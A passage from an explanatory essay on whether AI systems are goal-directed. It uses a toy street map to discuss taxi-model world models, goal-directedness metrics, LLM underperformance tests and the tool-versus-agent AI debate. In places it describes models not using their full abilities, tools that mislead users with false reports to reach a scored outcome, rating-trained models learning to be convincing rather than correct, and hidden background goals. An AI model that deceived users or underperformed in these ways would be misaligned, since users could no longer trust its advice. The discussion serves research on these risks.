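Some of the disagreement is over definitions. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the map if it accepts exactly the routes that the real streets allow. The random-walk model fails that standard regardless of how it works internally, and Beckmann and colleagues don't deny the failures. Which side is right matters little to a passenger, but it matters to someone trying to fix the model. A model with a false map needs better information about the streets, while one that loses track of its position might only need practice on long rides.

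*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* provides some evidence for the second remedy. It trained smaller models on the same random walks that Vafa and colleagues used, but for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% random detours, the model with ordinary next-token training completed 85% of rides, and the one that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. Beckmann and colleagues found that these smaller models had maps of about the same quality as the large one, but on long rides they tracked their position incorrectly on only 0.56% and 0.24% of moves, respectively, compared with 1.52% for the large model.

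### The best directions come from a worse map

These findings do not extend to the shortest-path model, the one most people would want to ask for directions. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections. They recovered the full set of legal moves for 18.1% of intersections, against 99.4% in the random-walk model. The shortest-path model completed no rides in their adversarial detour test.

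The model does have a working compass. When the researchers steered it, the model's direction of travel was off by a median of 25.8°, which is worse than the random-walk model but far better than the 90° expected from chance. A compass can apparently develop without much of a map. In a separate training run on random walks, the compass was accurate to about 25° after 1,500 of 300,000 updates, when fewer than 9% of intersections were readable.

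The 12.7% may understate what the shortest-path model has learned about its position. A trained classifier read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, so the model contains the information in some form. But editing the model with the classifier's patterns worked less often than editing it with the averages (20.5% versus 35.5% of the time). The model may use its position in a way that neither method captures.

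The shortest-path model is also smaller than the random-walk model and had far less training data, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the routes. The noisy shortest-path model is a better comparison because it is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more text in training. Yet only 17.1% of its intersections were readable, so the kind of route in the training data probably matters most.

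The shortest-path model finds the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a compass with an error of 25.8° seems too crude to achieve this alone. Part of the explanation may be that the new requests overlapped with the training routes. Every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so a single training route shows the right move towards its destination from each intersection along the way. The training set contains about 112 million moves, while Manhattan has only about 21 million combinations of current position and destination (4,580 × 4,580). Taxi rides cluster in busy areas, so many combinations never come up. But for a typical request, the training data could well have included the right move at most points along the route. A learned policy might then give the shortest route without comparing it with any other.

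This would also fit the sharp drop in the model's performance after detours. Every route in that training set follows the shortest path, so the model never needed to learn where a wrong turn leads.

### Whether following a compass is planning

Suppose that A, C, D and F lie on a straight line running east, with B off to the north. A driver who always takes the street that points most directly towards F will drive A-C-D-F and arrive in nine minutes, because a street's direction doesn't show that D-F is slow. A driver who compares the routes' total times will take A-C-B-F and arrive in five.

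Following a compass is therefore closer to a local rule than to search. It is a better rule than "take the shortest street", because it depends on the destination. If the destination changes, the compass turns and the taxi changes direction, which is enough to meet the loose definition of goal-directed behaviour given earlier. Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the model has a sense of direction that causes its moves, but they don't claim to have found the comparison of routes that search requires.

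The model has some of the information it would need to plan. The researchers could read from its activity during a ride, with 89.2% accuracy, which intersection each legal move would lead to, even for moves the taxi didn't take. This information covers only one move ahead, and it is still unknown whether the model ever chains such predictions together.

I think the choice of model also limits what we can conclude about search. Researchers have most closely studied the model trained on random walks, where planning is least useful because looking for short routes doesn't help predict a random walk. They know much less about how the model trained on shortest paths works, even though planning would help it predict its training routes.

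Small transformers can learn something closer to search. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) describes a model that finds paths through branching trees by starting at the goal and working back one level per layer. When a problem is too deep for this, the model combines partial paths and falls back on simple heuristics. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports models that appear to track the set of points reachable from each point in a graph, for all points at once, and then merge these sets to cover longer distances.

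*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a transformer with k layers looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, so five layers give 5 steps and eight give 33. The construction relies on attention that lets every position in the input draw on every other, including later ones. GPT-2-style models like the taxi models don't have this kind of attention. These studies also supply the connections in the prompt, while a taxi model has to store a map of the whole city in its weights.

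General chat models differ from the taxi models in more than size. A taxi model has learned only one city, and it can't write down two routes and add up the length of each before it answers. A chat model can, and its user can also paste in the map.

Vafa and colleagues came closest to testing such models with a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, so its compression score was only 0.21. The reanalysis of the taxi model makes such a low score weaker evidence of a missing world model than it seemed in 2024, though it still means that the answer can depend on how the user arrived at the question.

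## Definitions of goal-directedness applied to a route answer

A printed table, a navigation program and two kinds of language model can all give the route A-C-B-F. The table lists the quickest route between every pair of corners in the town. The program searches a database of streets for each request. One language model has learned only from quickest routes in the town, much as the shortest-path taxi model did in Manhattan. The other is a chat model whose user has typed in the six streets.

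The loose definition used so far, which looks for behaviour that changes with the goal, is too broad because it includes the table. A reader who looks up D instead of F finds a different route, but hardly anyone would say that the table is trying to get people to their destination. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, but these often give different results for the four systems.

### Goals as useful descriptions

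The best-known account is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's (*The Intentional Stance*, 1987). According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024), Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

The navigation program fits this account well. If the street from C to B closes, anyone can predict that the program will switch to A-B-F by assuming that it aims for the quickest route, which is much easier than tracing its code. The assumption adds nothing for the printed table, because anyone can read the entries. But a complete table for Manhattan would have about 21 million entries, and "it gives the shortest route" would be a very useful summary of them. The account therefore implies that a table can acquire a goal by getting longer, which seems odd.

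Karnofsky concedes that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, which points to a more general objection pressed by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A faulty program that always outputs A-C-D-F, the slowest route, scores perfectly under a utility function that gives one point for exactly that output and none for anything else. This "goal" predicts the program's behaviour only because we copied the behaviour into it.

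MacDermott and colleagues reply that we can define the goal over outcomes other than the system's own actions. If the points depend only on the arrival time at F, the letters themselves earn nothing, and the faulty program does as badly as possible. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions as a remedy.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, see two problems with a related proposal by Orseau and others, which counts a system as an agent if an objective lets us describe its behaviour more briefly. First, a system that makes a single choice between left and right already has a very short description, so no objective can shorten it. Second, the test is based only on what a system actually does, so a system can count as an agent just because its behaviour happens to fit an objective, and the Manhattan table would easily pass.

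### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a problem like the street map, the definition comes to

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(d | x) − log(1/n)].

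The sum runs over the system's choices, and the average is over its actual behaviour. Each choice d is made in a situation x with n options. The goal is a utility function, U, and π_β(d | x) is the probability that an imaginary chooser pursuing U would pick d. The number β sets how well that chooser chooses. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at very large β it always picks the best option. In between, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × the option's value), where the value takes later choices into account.

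Suppose two users of a model want to reach F. The first is at A and asks whether to take the street to B or to C. The second is at C and asks whether to take the street to B or to D. The right answer is C for the first user and B for the second. Let U be the number of questions the model answers correctly, and suppose it answers each correctly 80% of the time.

The best prediction comes from a chooser that is also right 80% of the time, which means β = log 4, or about 1.39. For one question, the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19, the same score MacDermott and colleagues calculate for a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. For two questions, the score is 0.39. A model that is always right gets the maximum, 2 × 0.69 = 1.39, and one that answers at random gets 0.

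A driver who always follows the shortest next street chooses correctly at A and incorrectly at C. No value of β predicts both choices better than guessing, so the score is 0. If we instead define U as minus the total minutes from A to F, the same two turns lead to the nine-minute route, the slowest on the map. The formula allows negative values of β, which describe a chooser that avoids the goal. A very negative β predicts both turns perfectly, so the driver now gets the maximum score of 1.39.

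MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score highly by doing as badly as possible, because they measure how unlikely it is that its performance is an accident. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score when the system does worse than random. That would correct the second score, but the score for the driver's two turns would still be either 0 or −1.39, depending on how we wrote down the goal.

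The choice of test questions also matters. On this map, the quickest route from A to any other corner starts by going to C, even when the destination is B (three minutes through C, four directly). A system that always outputs "go to C" at A therefore appears to serve the user, whatever destination the user names. The choice at C is more informative, because the correct next corner is B for someone going to F and D for someone going to D. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that the analysis of a system that takes instructions has to include the instruction along with the outcome.

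They also warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be largely uninformative, since any deterministic system is perfectly directed towards its own outputs. The score has to be based on a later outcome, such as when the driver arrives. But a system cannot score above zero for an outcome it does not affect. If the user throws the directions away, the model's score for getting the user to F is zero, even though the answer is the same. So the score measures the model together with a driver who follows its directions.

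MacDermott and colleagues tested a system in a small grid with a cliff along one side and found that the score fell towards zero as they made the system act more randomly. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. If all three routes from A to F took five minutes, even perfect directions would score zero for getting the driver there quickly.

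The score depends only on answers to the questions asked, so a correct printed table gets the same score as the navigation program. We have to change something to tell them apart.

### Whether the answer would change if its effects did

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

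In the map example, suppose vandals swap the signs at C, so that drivers who follow the sign to B end up at D, and vice versa. The best advice for reaching F is now to follow the sign to D. The printed table doesn't change, and neither does the route-trained transformer, which has fixed weights and receives only a start, a destination and the moves so far. The navigation program would react to a closed street if somebody updated its database, but it probably has no field for swapped signs. A user can tell the chat model about the signs, and it may well reply "follow the sign to D".

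All four would adapt if we included the people who maintain them. The publisher could print a new table, engineers could rewrite the program, and researchers could retrain the transformer on new routes. Kenton and colleagues make this point about a thermostat. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

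This is a helpful way to think about the route-trained transformer. It gives good directions because its training rewarded good predictions of quick routes, and the same training process would have produced different directions for a different town. Someone who calls the trained model goal-directed may be describing its training.

The chat model is a harder case. Its weights are also frozen, but Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they note that natural language makes it easy to inform people. A chat model that changes its advice after reading about the signs seems to pass the same test. A critic could reply that the model's policy, its complete rule for turning prompts into answers, never changed, and that the news about the signs was just another input. The definition does not settle whether this counts as adapting, and Kenton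 and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes.

Recovering from a detour is not enough for a model to count as goal-directed. The taxi model trained on random walks usually reached its destination after researchers overrode some of its moves, but it did so by applying the same policy from a new position.

The formal version of the test also requires that a system adapting for the sake of some result stop adapting when its outputs can no longer affect that result. Suppose a user writes, "I'm taking the bus whatever you tell me, but what would be the quickest drive now that the signs are wrong?" A driver who cared only about getting this person to F would have no reason to work out the route, but the chat model would presumably work it out anyway. The navigation program also recalculates a route whether or not anybody is in the car.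 By this stricter standard, neither system's answer is a decision aimed at the user's arrival; at most, it is aimed at being correct.

A similar condition separates ends from means. A driver on the way to F cares how long it takes to reach B only because B leads to F. If the street from B to F were closed, a change in the travel time from C to B should no longer affect the driver's route. If it still did, we would suspect that reaching B was a goal in itself.

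Other researchers leave out the creation process. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a planning problem in which part of the world is hidden. Under their approach, even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation. Kenton and colleagues cite a more demanding 2020 proposal by Richard Ngo, in which goal-directedness involves self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility, among other things. None of the four route systems clearly has all of these.

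### Using the abilities it has

A model may give A-B-F because it cannot find anything better, or because it does not use an ability that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they measure it as

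GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result the model could get by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

On the street map, the result is minus the travel time. A driver who picks streets at random takes 6.5 minutes on average. Suppose a model adds up each route correctly when a user asks about the routes one by one. If it used that ability fully, it would choose A-C-B-F, which takes five minutes. If it instead answers A-B-F, which takes six, it scores (−6 + 6.5) / (−5 + 6.5) = 0.33. Suppose instead that the model is worse at arithmetic and calculates that A-C-B-F takes seven minutes. A-B-F is then the best choice it could make, so the same answer scores 1.

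Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, in sets of three, four or five blocks:

- Information gathering. The model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, and the model can measure as often as it likes.
- Cognitive effort. The model knows the heights and divides the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
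- Plan and execute. The model also has to build the two towers, step by step. There is a 20% chance that the software replaces an action with a random one, and a 20% chance that it adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to its report.
- Combined. The model builds the two equal towers but has to measure the blocks first.

They tested the skills separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation.

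In March and April 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted every combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway.

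The goal-directedness score depended on more than skill. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they built the towers about as well as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models also ranked fairly similarly across tasks, including one in which a 15-block tower fell down and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

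Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on information gathering when its instructions included "really go for it", and worse when they included a statement that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what it was capable of.

A model could also score low because it failed to see how the parts fit together, which is a planning problem rather than a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also ruled out the longer text of the larger tasks as the cause. The Gemini transcript is good evidence for their interpretation because the model stated the better method before using the worse one. However, their results are a poor guide to the models of 2026 because they left out reasoning models,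 which often invented the environment's replies and so were hard to score.

The taxi model trained on random walks produced wandering routes, but an internal edit made them much shorter, so the model evidently had some ability to produce direct routes that it did not normally use.

### A chat model on a grid

Behavioural scores can't show whether a model is ignoring its goal or pursuing it with an inaccurate map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined the model's internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to cross a grid of squares to a goal in as few steps as possible. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. The model reasoned briefly in writing, chose one step, and received the updated grid.

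The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. Obstacle density ran from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops) in steps of 0.2. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They compared its moves with those of A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm that explores first the routes with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining.

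The model always made an optimal move on open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves in full mazes were optimal. A rule such as "move towards the goal" is enough on an open grid, so the perfect score is not evidence of search. We would expect the drop in mazes if the model relied heavily on a sense of direction, like the taxi models with their goal compass. But a model that searched and made more mistakes on harder problems would show a similar drop.

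Rotating the grid, reflecting it, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change the model's performance. This supports the loose definition, since the model's behaviour followed the goal to its new position.

The researchers also put keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

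Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with goals because the games in its training data often involve collecting keys. Approaching the useless key is a small example of behaviour that the user's goal does not explain. It need not mean that the model has a goal of collecting keys, since a habit of approaching keys would produce the same behaviour.

To find out what the model represented about the grid, the researchers trained a small neural network to identify each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The network was right about 70% of the time. A simpler linear classifier reached at most 39.1%, according to the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues. The decoded maps often marked several squares near the true position as the model's own position or the goal. On most grid sizes, these squares were on average less than two steps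 from the true position.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map:

| Grid width | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of real mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
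| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues take the last column as evidence that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figures support it less than they seem to. When the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even a random move fits the map half the time. The model's moves also fitted the real grid at least as well as they fitted the decoded map at every size. This suggests that the decoded map misses some of the information the model uses, as would be expected, since the model can still read the grid in its prompt. The poster reports that the maps explain more of the behaviour when the researchers allow several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

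The researchers looked for plans in a similar way, training a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 40.3% of the time and the first four moves right 13% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.4% for random guessing. After the model reasoned, accuracy rose to 53.9% for the first move but fell to 9% for the first four. The proportion of correct squares in the decoded maps also fell, from 75% to 60%.

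So the model's activity contains some information about later moves. That information may not be much of a plan, since knowing only the rough direction of the goal is enough to predict several moves better than chance. Unlike Beckmann and colleagues in their work on the taxi model, the researchers did not edit the map or the plan to see whether the moves changed, and they say they have not established a causal link.

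They had also hoped to test grids that were only partly visible to the model. They gave up because GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking needlessly and heading for known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. With failures this frequent, they could not tell whether the model was pursuing some other goal or was just bad at the task.

### Whose goal it is

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model supplied the goal. This does not by itself rule out goal-directedness. A taxi driver's driving is goal-directed even though her passenger chooses the destination. But she also has goals that last from one passenger to the next, such as earning a living, and it is less clear whether a chat model has anything similar.

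The online dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness. A system with the first kind works towards one fixed goal in every context. A system with the second kind is good at working towards goals in general, but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. A chat model that gives A-C-B-F to a user going to F, and A-C-D to a user going to D, shows only the second kind. One participant, Matt, argues that high capability implies the second kind but not the first, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous.

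Matt gives the example of a system that could carry out a six-month machine-learning project, planning, testing ideas and changing course, but would pursue its goal only by certain methods. It would never consider hacking into a server for more computing power, even if it knew how. Matt adds that a system might look ahead when it plays chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

The other participant thinks such a system is unstable, because research constantly requires noticing that some knowledge is missing and finding it. A system that had learned to do this across thousands of problems would be unlikely to leave a large part of its knowledge out of its planning. Matt replies that systems may become more capable mostly by memorising more useful habits, which work well together in familiar areas. They published the dialogue unfinished, without agreeing.

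We could test a model for a fixed goal by changing the street map. If the street from D to F took one minute instead of seven, the best route would be A-C-D-F, which would take three minutes. A model that kept sending drivers through B, on this map and on hundreds of others, would be pursuing a goal besides the user's request, perhaps to bring traffic to a shop there. The experiments described here were not designed to find such goals. Everitt and colleagues tested only for the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and perhaps to keep their answers short. A model with a background goal of finishing quickly would have a reason to measure each block only once.

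It is also hard to state exactly which goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how we could distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. The route A-C-B-F fits the goals "reach F", "reach F in under six minutes" and "reach F by way of B". Changing the map can help us tell these three apart, but we can always add another condition to the goal.

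Settings with more than one decision-maker raise a different problem. If a navigation company sends every driver in town through C and B, those streets become slow, so the best advice for one driver depends on what the other drivers are told. The usual formulas treat the rest of the world as fixed. Methods without this assumption quickly require too much computation.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their weaker examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, which seems right, since its behaviour doesn't show whether it is pursuing cheese. Their point about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer, and the driver whose two turns scored either zero or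 the maximum shows how much this can matter. But people who agree on a goal and on the outcomes to measure will calculate the same score. The score is therefore relative to those choices, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

Whether a language model has desires is a further question. Arghal and colleagues cite Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). Interpretationists, who include Dennett, hold that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour. An interpretationist could reasonably say that a chat model wants to answer the user's question, because that desire explains its replies about F, D and the swapped signs equally well. A desire for the user to arrive explains less, because the model would also answer someone who was taking the bus.

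Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the concept is precise enough for a clear answer. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, and whether someone can want cheese without being aware of it. These experiments measured only behaviour and internal activity, so they can't settle the question for people who think a desire has to involve some feeling.

The table below applies the definitions to the four systems. The second row assumes that a driver follows the directions.

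| Definition | Printed table | Navigation program | Route-trained transformer | Chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A goal is a useful way to predict the answers | Only if the table is very long | Yes | Yes on ordinary trips, but not after detours | Yes, if its answers are usually right |
| MEG for a quick arrival | Full score if the entries are right | Full score | Close to full on ordinary trips | Depends on its accuracy |
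| Adapts when its answers have different effects | No | Only to changes in its street data | No | Probably, if the user describes the change |
| Adapts once its makers learn of the change | Yes, in a new edition | Yes | Yes, through retraining | Yes |
| Stops adapting when its answers cannot affect arrival | No, as it never adapts | No | No, as it never adapts | Probably not |
| Uses its abilities fully towards the given goal | Does not apply | Yes | Unclear, as its skills are hard to test separately | Not fully, for most models tested in 2025 |

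## What separates answering a question from being an agent

Each of these four systems only returns a route, and somebody else decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky thought this arrangement could make even very capable AI systems much safer, and people have argued about it since 2012.

### Karnofsky's argument

The argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, has three premises:

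1. Planning and acting are separate steps. A program first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has. Programmers can leave out the step that carries out the action.
2. Instead of acting, the program can display what it found, including the best action, its likely results and other actions that scored well.
3. The program has no reason to trick the user. Its instructions are to calculate and then to display the calculation, and neither is an instruction to make the score come true. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be a mistake rather than manipulation.

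Karnofsky concluded that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an equally intelligent agent. He also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because nearly all software can already run as a tool. Watson, IBM's quiz program, spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each instead. He was less sure that planning and acting would remain separate steps in a general intelligence. He described this expectation as an intuition and wrote that a copy of a human brain might not allow the separation.

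The premises clearly hold for a program that adds up the travel time for each of the three routes on the town map and prints 6, 5 and 9 minutes beside them. They fit a language model less well. The model outputs only text, so it is easy to leave out the driving, but it may have no list of scores to display. The same network produces both the route and any explanation the model gives.

The third premise is weaker too. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say two main forces shape current general-purpose models: predicting how texts continue and giving answers that human raters will like. A model that learns from ratings may learn to be convincing when being right is harder, even though nobody told it to trick people.

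### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He discussed a program that Karnofsky had sketched for Jaan Tallinn. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome according to the user's wishes, and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch didn't explain how the program would understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good plan without trying every plan, or explain the plan to the user.

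Finding a good plan without trying them all is a problem even for road maps. Yudkowsky would have started with A*, the algorithm Arghal and colleagues used as their standard, and moved to weighted A* if necessary. Weighted A* usually finishes sooner because it multiplies A*'s estimate of the time remaining by some number, say 2, before adding it to the time used so far.

Suppose the estimates are perfect, at two minutes from B to F and four from C to F. The program scores starting towards B as 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 and starting towards C as 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. It therefore continues from B, reaches F in six minutes, and stops because 6 is less than 9, without finding the five-minute route through C. The method guarantees only that its route takes at most twice as long as the best one, so the route the user gets depends on the search method as well as the question.

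Explaining the plan is harder still. If someone asks why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could score the program on its explanations, but then they would have to choose what earns a good score, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious choices go wrong.

Suppose the program scores well when it predicts travel time accurately. If the streets to and from B sometimes jam and the streets along A-C-D-F never do, the program should recommend A-C-D-F, because its prediction of nine minutes will always be right. Suppose instead that it scores well when the driver arrives early, and that this driver distrusts side streets. A false report that the street from A to B is closed would get her to take A-C-B-F and save her a minute. Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a commenter, in which a program tells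 a patient that death is certain, and the prediction comes true because the patient gives up and dies.

Karnofsky's tool avoids this by choosing the route on minutes alone and showing it in a fixed display. That works for the town map, where the user can add 1 + 2 + 2, but not for a plan so long that something has to choose what to leave out. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may omit a downside that matters to people, or make a suggestion look as attractive as possible. So Yudkowsky's objection applies mainly to tools that compose their explanations, as chat models do.

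Yudkowsky also doubted that giving advice is the normal way for software to work. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without a person approving each action. He still thought a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, though building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

### Replacing "display" with "execute"

The last line of the program Karnofsky sketched reports the best action. If a programmer changes that line to carry out the action, the tool becomes something like an agent, and the rest of the program stays the same. Commenters raised this as an objection, but Karnofsky had described both versions himself and thought the ease of choosing between them was an advantage.

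This means the tool's safety depends on who can edit the last line. Karnofsky considered the worry that people racing for power would choose agents, and replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about how to build a friendly agent. He thought the remedy was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable answer about what the institute should have studied, but it doesn't remove the danger that someone will choose to build an agent.

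The change also doesn't produce an agent. If the street from C to B is closed, a van that follows A-C-B-F without looking will drive to C and hit the barrier. An agent has to observe the barrier and choose again, which requires more than one new line.

### Why people might build agents anyway

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument and a separate argument about capability. The economic argument is that customers want results. A person who asks for directions to a museum wants to get there, preferably without driving. Human approval also limits how fast a system can run. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the overall speed. In general, if the person's share of the time is h, the maximum speed-up is 1/h.

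People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first improved play by choosing among the program's suggestions. But by around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. The pressure to make that move also differs between tasks. A twenty-second delay is too long when approving a trade but matters little when reading directions for a five-minute drive. The economic argument is also about what people will choose to build, so it gives no reason to think that a tool must actually be an agent.

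The capability argument is that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps, because it can always decline to act and give an answer instead. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

Acting can improve an answer, as the town map shows. Suppose the street from C to B is closed on 30% of mornings and drivers discover this only at C. Going by way of C then takes an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2 minutes, so the best fixed advice is A-B-F, which takes six minutes. A program that can query a traffic service first will recommend A-C-B-F on mornings when the street is open and A-B-F on the others, for an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3 minutes.

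The query improves the answer by 0.7 minutes, but the program still doesn't drive. Karnofsky had allowed for this kind of action. He suggested that a tool could have a fixed set of safe, simple ways to collect data, and that people could review its requests for more until experience showed that a kind of request no longer needed review.

Gwern also counts choices inside the computation as actions, such as which part of the input to process or how long to keep calculating. By that standard, A* acts when it examines C before B. Good planners probably have to make such choices. But examining a street does not move a car, so calling these choices "actions" overstates what this part of the argument shows. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment, only many layers, and that a program can do more when it controls more of them. That added capability is a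 good reason to expect developers to keep giving programs more control.

Neither camp's predictions have held up entirely. A commenter in *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* judged both fairly wrong, because AI systems had become much more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The commenter still expected agents to arrive eventually. In an interview recorded in April 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the world is now demanding and building agents with goals.

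### A question answerer in a loop

Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn even a system with no goals into an agent. A user asks the system how to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, gives it the resulting observations, and asks again. A scaffold can automate all of these steps.

Suppose a scaffold controls a van at A and stores one line of text, "Destination: F". It sends the model this line, the van's position and the street map. The model outputs A-C-B-F, and the scaffold drives the van to C, which takes one minute. The van's camera then detects a barrier across the street to B. The scaffold adds the closure to its notes and queries the model again with C as the starting point. The model outputs C-D-F, and the van arrives eight minutes later. The whole trip takes nine minutes. If the scaffold's notes had included the closure at the start, the van could have taken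 A-B-F and arrived three minutes sooner.

The model answered two planning queries and did nothing else. The scaffold supplied execution, observation, memory, repeated querying and a goal that persisted across queries. The table shows what happens if any one of these is missing.

| Missing part | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Execution | The route appears on a screen and the van stays at A |
| Observation | The van tries to drive through the barrier at C |
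| Repeated querying | The camera detects the barrier, but the van has no new route and waits at C |
| Memory | The van may repeat a failed attempt |
| Persistent goal | The second query gives the van's position but no destination |

Memory matters most when the van can turn back. If the street between A and C is two-way, the van should respond to the barrier by returning to A and going through B. But if the scaffold no longer has a record of the closure when the van reaches A, the model will recommend C again. The van will keep driving between A and C until someone intervenes, even though each answer is correct for the question asked.

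The persistent goal in this loop is just the stored line. If someone changes it to "Destination: D" while the van is at C, the next answer will send the van to D, and nothing in the scaffold will resist the change. (Longer loops also give mistakes more chances to build up.)

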